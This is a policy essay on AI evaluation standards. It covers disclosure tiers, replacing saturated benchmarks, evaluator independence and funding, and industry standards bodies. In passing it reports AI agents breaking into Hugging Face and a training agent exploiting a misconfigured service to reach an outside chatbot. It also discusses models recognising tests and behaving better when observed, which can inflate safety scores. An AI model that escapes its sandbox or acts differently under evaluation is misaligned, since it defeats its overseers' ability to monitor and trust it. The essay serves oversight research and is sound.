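One remedy is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public could see the method, the scores and the numbered results for each question. Vetted experts could also see the questions and the elicitation techniques, and a single trusted body could see the logs and the trade secrets. Each group could then check what the developer had told the groups with less access.

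METR has already done some of this checking by comparing Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which readers could not have discovered from that report alone.

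If a developer withholds a sensitive detail, STREAM still gives credit if the developer shares it with an independent body and that body makes a statement about it. The value of such a statement depends on what it covers. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. METR (2026) received the five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the report relied.

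A meta-standard could require every statement to cover the same points: what the outside evaluator saw, what it requested but didn't receive, whether the missing evidence changed its conclusion, and whether the reasons for withholding that evidence were good. METR's November assessment comes close to covering some of these points. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation, mentions a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

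Confidential sharing also creates a new target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a body that held every developer's logs would be a far more attractive target.

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows how much a trusted body may have to concede to developers. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

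The last concession is serious for anyone who wants comparable evaluations, because a body that holds several developers' private data is in the best position to compare them. It could publish a ranking, or say which developers had passed a threshold, without revealing how any developer achieved its result. Developers would have to agree to this before they saw the results and give up the right to withdraw quietly, since a company that expected to come last would have good reason to withdraw.

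## Revising evaluation standards as models change

Published scores are useful only while the test can still distinguish between models. The ISEAL Code allows five years between reviews of a scheme's intended impacts, and the current Code came into force about 16 months after its first public consultation. AI models took only 14 months to go from solving almost none of one of the hardest mathematics tests to solving almost all of it.

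### How FrontierMath Tier 4 ran out

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The research group Epoch AI runs it and keeps nearly all the problems private. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the news site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to rank them.

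The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch released version 2 on 12 June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. Two of those are public and don't count towards the main score, which leaves 41. Astra's 97.6% therefore looks like 40 out of 41, which would leave a better model only one more problem to gain. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's figures of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (36 problems each) and 73.2% for its Claude Opus 5 (30 problems).

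The change of version can't explain the rise. Removing seven of the 48 problems would alone raise the best score at launch, two or three problems, to 7% at most. The effect on middling scores could be larger. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, and its score could become anything from 27% to 44%, depending on which seven Epoch removed.

A leak is another possible explanation, but the scores don't support it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions, yet GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had.

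OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two other tests as saturated, ExploitBench and ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's blog, contrasts this with 63% from those who measure performance on the test. A rule for retiring saturated tests would have to specify whose score counts. Otherwise a developer could get a test retired by reporting a score from its own most favourable set-up.

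### Calendars, triggers and emergencies

An owner could review its tests more often. On a fixed schedule, a review begins without anyone having to notice a problem or admit to one. However, a short interval can make testing worse. Anthropic's first safety policy required testing every three months, and the company once finished three days late. In 2024, it concluded that the deadline was leading its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and extended the interval to six months.

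In the same revision, Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. A scheme owner could get the same flexibility without letting every developer choose its own tests by putting the tests in an annex that a technical committee could replace within weeks. The main standard, which the owner would revise slowly, would set out the purpose of each test, the scoring rules and the meaning of the thresholds.

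Some events should trigger a revision regardless of the schedule, such as a test nearing saturation. The best Tier 4 score rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month. If writing and checking a replacement takes six months, the owner should have started when the best model reached about 58%. Starting even earlier would be safer because progress comes in jumps. Version 2 lasted only about three months.

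A second trigger for revision is an incident, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. OpenAI announced stricter rules for training on 18 August and published a fuller account of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release on 18 November.

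New capabilities are a third trigger. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Ordinary work can also reveal the need for revision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used for long tasks and that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

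Emergencies leave no time for consultation. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was one of those, the new rule didn't work as intended. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it added two independent barriers. It has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

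An AI code could divide the work as follows. The times are those that ISEAL and OpenAI actually took.

| Revision | Who starts it | Whom they consult | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The scheme owner, on a fixed date | The public | About 16 months for the ISEAL Code, plus 18 months to adjust |
| Trigger | Anyone with evidence can ask, and the owner must answer | Testers, developers and outside experts | About six weeks for OpenAI's new training rules |
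| Emergency | The owner or a developer | Their own experts at first, the public afterwards | Two and a half hours for OpenAI to stop the work, 11 days to fix the cause |

The emergency route should be open only to changes that make a standard stricter. If developers could also use it to relax a threshold, they would soon start treating commercial pressure as an emergency. Emergency changes could expire after six months unless the standard's owner confirmed them after a consultation, so that a hasty rule didn't become permanent by default.

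### Linking an old test to a new one

Replacing a test breaks the record. If the best model scores 90% on the old test and 75% on the new one, it hasn't become less capable. To compare scores before and after the change, the owner can run the same reference models on both tests. Here are three imaginary ones, with their odds of solving a task in brackets:

| Reference model | Old test | New test |
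|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (1 to 1) | 25% (1 to 3) |
| B | 75% (3 to 1) | 50% (1 to 1) |
| C | 90% (9 to 1) | 75% (3 to 1) |

The drop in percentage points varies, but each model's odds on the new test are a third of its odds on the old one. To convert a new score, the owner multiplies the odds by three. A later model that scores 90% on the new test has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, or about 96% on the old test.

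Thresholds also have to change when the test changes. A danger threshold of 75% on the old test corresponds to 50% on the new one. If the owner forgot to update it, model B would drop below the threshold and might lose its safeguards, although the model had not changed.

This method is approximate, since tasks within a test differ in difficulty, and it fails if the owner waits too long. Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, which gives odds of 40 to 1. Solving one fewer would have given 19.5 to 1, and solving all 41 would have made the odds infinite. The owner therefore has to run both tests while the reference models still get a fair number of the old tasks wrong.

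The link also fails if the two tests measure different things. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze reports that it scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Its score may have dropped partly because the new tasks are harder and partly because it remembered some of the old flaws. A model that remembered fewer would drop less, so no single conversion would be right for both models. The owner could test at least three reference models from different developers to see whether their scores all shift by a similar amount. If they don't, it should start a new series of scores and set a new threshold.

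Reference models must also stay the same. A company can update or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable one. But the best downloadable models are some months behind the frontier, so a link based only on them would have to be extrapolated beyond the scores at which it had been checked.

### How developers have revised their own frameworks

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, a risk on which its recent models had already reached "medium". OpenAI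 said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. It also added categories for models that might copy themselves or conceal their abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

OpenAI's changes since the Hugging Face break-in have mostly gone the other way. In August 2026 it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. The guidelines are an early version, and OpenAI is still writing the framework that will codify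 them.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first revision came after 13 months, but the last five versions appeared between February and July 2026. Some earlier changes narrowed the company's obligations. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one, because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than from a stolen model.

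The most disputed change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included that promise, and GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It may still pause in other cases.

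The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* attributes the revision to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments under competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this oversimplifies the situation but doesn't seem wrong, and reports that some critics now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless.

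A single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its framework to require itself to disclose when it had redacted a public risk report. In the same version, it stopped promising to share the fully unredacted report with all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to share it with at least 200 employees, because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. The number of revisions a developer makes therefore can't show whether its framework is getting stricter or looser. An AI code could require developers to label each change as stricter, looser or neutral, and to give a reason for each.

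### Would a duty to explain have changed anything?

Anthropic has already done much of what such a duty would require. It gave its reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, assessed how well the old policy had worked, and keeps a public record of changes. But outsiders had no formal say before the policy changed. The board is required to consult only the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, and the company doesn't have to publish the text until the day it takes effect.

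After version 3.0 came out, readers' comments led Anthropic to clarify two passages in version 3.1, released 37 days later. One had left it uncertain whether AI "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI's abilities or in researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant progress in AI's abilities. This definition determines when the company's strictest safeguards apply. An earlier consultation would probably have caught the problem before the policy came into force.

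Public consultation probably would not have saved Anthropic's promise to pause, because no public comment could have changed what its competitors did. Consultation might have produced a milder revision, such as a temporary exemption that Anthropic had to justify each year.

A duty to publish evidence is more promising in the case of OpenAI's decision on persuasion. It would have required OpenAI to explain why terms of service and monitoring could replace a test on which its models' scores were rising. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so the question evidently wasn't settled. Such a duty therefore seems more likely to improve technical decisions than to stop a company from giving up a burdensome promise.

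### When models recognise the test

A test can also become less reliable without any rise in scores, because models learn to tell it apart from real use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The company's safety policy also says that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

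A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its safety score. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 60% of the test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer could report a fourfold improvement, although only the model's ability to recognise tests had improved.

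Reference models wouldn't correct this, because each might recognise the old test at a different rate. An owner could instead compare misbehaviour in tests with misbehaviour in monitored use, and revise the test when the gap widens. This comparison is imperfect, since real requests differ from test prompts and a model may detect the monitoring.

More realistic tests should help, because they should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. According to 日本時事新聞, before OpenAI lets staff use a model outside its isolated research systems, it replays records of real work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave. But the records contain OpenAI's own code and internal business, which it has little reason to give Anthropic or Google. Each developer would probably have to build its test from its own records, following a common rule for choosing tasks and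 marking results, and the scores would be less comparable than those from a shared set of questions.

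## Independent evaluators: competence, access and conflicts of interest

If a developer builds a test from its own records, rivals can't repeat the test, so someone with access to those records has to check that the developer followed the common rule. A meta-standard therefore needs rules about who does the checking, what they may see and who pays them.

### First, second and third parties

In first-party assurance, an organisation checks itself, as OpenAI does when it runs ExploitBench on Astra. In second-party assurance, a customer checks the product. A bank, for example, might try to trick Claude with hidden instructions before buying access. In third-party assurance, the checker neither supplies the product nor has a user's interest in it. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in 2025 don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a competitor has an interest in the result without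 being a customer.

A developer may still pick and pay its third-party evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says its members want outsiders to confirm safety claims, provide independent methods and add expertise "in appropriate contexts". All three support assessments by the developer's own staff. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, wanted more independence than this. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports her complaint that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

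It also helps to separate measuring from checking, which take different skills and have separate standards in other industries. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements outside traditional financial auditing. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the check and the practitioner who carries it out. When OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions on Astra, it was both the responsible party and the measurer. A practitioner could have checked the score by reading a sample of the logs and confirming the model version, without repeating the whole test.

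### Who accredits the checkers

ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to have competent staff, control threats to their impartiality, show that their methods suit their purpose and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They must also compare their performance with that of other laboratories where they can, often through a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same sample.

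AI evaluators could check whether their scores are comparable by testing the same frozen copy of a model. Suppose three of them give it the same 300 hacking tasks and report scores of 41%, 43% and 58%. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the third. That evaluator may have allowed more attempts or found a better prompt. Its score isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody has to explain the difference before readers can compare that evaluator's scores with the others'.

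ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies that assess laboratories and certifiers. These bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, which helps a laboratory's results gain acceptance abroad.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems. These auditors check whether a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, which covers its policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. If Anthropic held a certificate from an accredited auditor, customers would know that it had a working process for assessing risk, but not whether a particular model, such as Mythos 5.1, could hack into a bank.

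Accredited laboratories would come closer to answering that, but accreditation depends on sound methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Methods also go out of date, as ExploitBench did. Accreditors can partly deal with this by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within a field without a new assessment each time.

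Evaluators' qualifications are still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the skills and independence that outside evaluators need. An AI code could start with proficiency tests, because evaluators can compare their measurements before anyone agrees on how much danger is acceptable.

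### AEF-1 and its gaps

Competent evaluators can still have reasons to please a developer. Six companies pledged in a September 2026 White House accord to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR reports that evaluators have weak bargaining power.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for instance, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce were early adopters.

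*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist leaves large loopholes. The question about employment covers only current jobs, so METR could answer "No" even though one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

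Bak-Coleman found this case in METR's own disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers talks about a job, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed those talks. A better checklist question would cover recent jobs, consulting and pending offers.

Investment from a developer's competitor could make an evaluator too harsh, which would distort comparisons as much as leniency would. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested the year before, would be one of its embedded assessors, who work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement on that basis. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

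Banning every such tie might leave too few people who can do the work. Bak-Coleman points to a compromise used by two American heart associations, which let someone with ties to a competing drug's maker discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI code could similarly let a conflicted specialist help design a test while someone else interprets the results.

### The Forum's letter and Anthropic's terms

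More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work from the letter's proposals. The signatories ask developers to embed several evaluators with different expertise and to let them speak directly to the board. They also ask for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, when an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

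Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought substantial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems.

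Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

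According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access and tokens for running their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

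| | The Forum's letter | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings, and funding that would survive unflattering ones | No fee; donors fund METR |
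| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited process for narrow redactions | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question them |
| Conflicts | No ownership or control by frontier developers, and no other significant business with them | No shares in Anthropic; the team works separately from METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects |

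The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still worry that the developer won't renew its contract, which is why the letter's request for secure funding matters.

METR isn't paid a contract fee, but it could still lose its access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client's staff might have to withdraw from an audit.

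Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Removing Anthropic's veto answers part of the criticism, but the team of six is still small, and Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

### What METR could establish from a risk report

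On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, METR published a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR carried out the review under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

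The chapter concerns the danger that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

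Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

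The reviewers could reach these conclusions without seeing any raw data, because a reader can tell from a document alone that its evidence doesn't support its claims. But like ISEAL's evaluators, who also work from documents, they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had left out tests with embarrassing results. A review like this is therefore better at exposing a weak argument than at confirming a strong one. Their reason for agreeing also may not hold for long, since the next model may be more capable.

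Even a document review can change what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then released an updated review alongside the original. The update anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

METR had much more information when it examined the August report's chapter on automated research, because Anthropic gave it extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers comparing developers need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and here the developer and an informed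 outsider could reasonably disagree about that.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access. To see how access differs from evidence, suppose an evaluator reads 300 logs chosen at random from a developer's internal use of a model and finds no misbehaviour. If the evaluator would recognise any misbehaviour in the logs, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the developer picked the 300 logs, the evaluator has had the same amount of access but can't infer anything about the rate.

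An AI code could require evaluators to report how they chose the logs they read and the people they interviewed. Before its embedded team began work, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. This would help because people may say less when a manager is listening.

Even a well-chosen sample describes only the model and period it came from. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today.

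The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. These range from AAL-1, where auditors examine a system for a limited time, to AAL-4, where they continuously verify a developer's claims using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. AVERI wants auditors to be independent and to have deep, secure access to non-public information. According to the security blog RockCyber, AVERI recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI now and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. AVERI considers the two highest levels not yet feasible.

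Such labels would help readers distinguish between METR's two reviews of the August report, which have similar titles but rest on very different amounts of evidence. They could also mislead if developers advertised the level as a safety rating, because a high level could mean the auditor was certain that the model was dangerous. Readers would need to know who paid for the audit and who could edit the report, since a high level of assurance means little if the developer can suppress the findings.

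### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required many polluting factories to commission environmental audits. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

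Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so a factory couldn't reward a favourable report with money or more work. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Firms that audited factories under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better set of auditors.

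Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the normal variation between factories, but the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses.

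### What would carry over to AI

Repeat measurements should work at least as well for AI benchmarks as for factory emissions, because a second evaluator can test an identical copy of a model, whereas emissions vary from day to day. Broader judgements, such as METR's view that the risk from misalignment was low, have no true value to check them against. One way to test an evaluator's skill would be to train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the evaluator detects it.

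Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. If only two organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, each developer will keep being assigned the same two. Assignment would still remove the developer's power to choose the more lenient one. It wouldn't stop the developer from hiring the evaluator's staff, so a code would also need a waiting period before staff could move to a developer they had evaluated. That might put people off becoming evaluators, since AI companies are an obvious next employer.

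The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's factories sent their audits to a regulator that could punish them or even close them. Without such a regulator, the new payment system might make AI evaluators more honest, but developers could still ignore their findings unless customers or the public reacted.

### A common fund for evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool much like Gujarat's. It cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. Under the plan, frontier developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet eligibility criteria and would rotate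 between companies after a set period.

Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the leading companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fee of a large American company.

If a six-person team cost an illustrative $3 million a year, even the smallest of these contributions would cover three teams. Finding the people may be harder than paying them, particularly if evaluators can't have worked recently for a developer. The fund could spend part of its early income on training evaluators and running proficiency tests.

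Evaluators funded by donations aren't paid directly by developers, but Koivula and Tlaie consider donations unpredictable and too small. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Pooling developers' contributions doesn't remove the industry's influence either, because developers could threaten to stop contributing. A fixed formula for contributions and a commitment of several years would weaken that threat.

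The pool also doesn't solve the access problem that METR already faces. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see anything private. Outsiders can test public models without an invitation, and speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors", or legal protection, for people who do. But this protection wouldn't give anyone access to internal logs or unreleased models.

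Developers would have to promise access as well as money, because a developer that could turn evaluators away at will would regain most of the influence it gave up by paying into the pooled fund. When they joined, developers could agree to admit any qualified evaluator the fund assigned, on the same terms for access and publication. They would need a way to object to a conflict of interest or security risk, but someone else should decide whether the objection was valid.

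## Industry-run standards bodies

If a developer objects to an evaluator, someone else has to rule on the objection. Developers could set up and fund a body to do this and to write shared rules on testing. It might be a club that publishes advice, which developers could ignore with little consequence, an association that governs how each developer writes its own standard, or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and partly runs to make and enforce rules for its members. A broker, for example, can lose its business if it defies its self-regulatory organisation.

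### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, the main conditions for joining are developing and deploying frontier models, showing a strong commitment to their safety, and being willing to contribute to joint projects. SecureBio couldn't join on these terms, because it writes tests and doesn't build frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

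The Forum's members fund it and help its staff write its papers. None of its founding aims involves checking whether members follow the advice in those papers, and a member that ignores the advice risks, at most, losing its membership.

The Forum's papers on evaluation have mostly described good practice in running safety tests, classifying tests for biological risks, and deciding when to bring in outside assessors. In November 2026 it went further and published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, with comments open until 21 December. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

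Suppose one developer reports two jailbreaks and another reports twenty. The first developer's two might get a model to answer any hacking request for anyone who pastes in a paragraph, while the other's twenty might each work on a single question after hours of effort. Rating both lists on a common scale would show that the shorter one is more alarming. It wouldn't show how hard each developer had looked, since testers can rate only the jailbreaks they find.

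### An association on ISEAL's model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. An association like ISEAL would leave all five frameworks in place and write rules for how each company makes and revises its own.

For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their different definitions of dangerous hacking ability, as long as each company explained its definition, consulted outsiders before changing it and published full test results. Readers still might not know whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous, but they could see whether the ratings differed because of the models or the definitions.

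If the association copied ISEAL closely, its rules would be written by a committee on which developers lacked a controlling vote, and members' fees would cover much of the cost. Independent evaluators would check each company's documents. A company that refused to comply could no longer call its framework compliant, but it could still release models.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI supports, plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. One aim is to produce evidence that people can reuse when different organisations have built the model, the infrastructure and the application. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic tool might rely on an earlier assessment of the model inside it.

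Appia would interpret standards that others have written but wouldn't set rules for how to write them, so this isn't quite a meta-standard. Appia could still make assessments more consistent, because two auditors who apply the same vague clause often look for different evidence.

### FINRA and the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates US brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's board and staff write its rules, and its examiners inspect member firms, which fund it through fees. Public members must outnumber industry members on its board.

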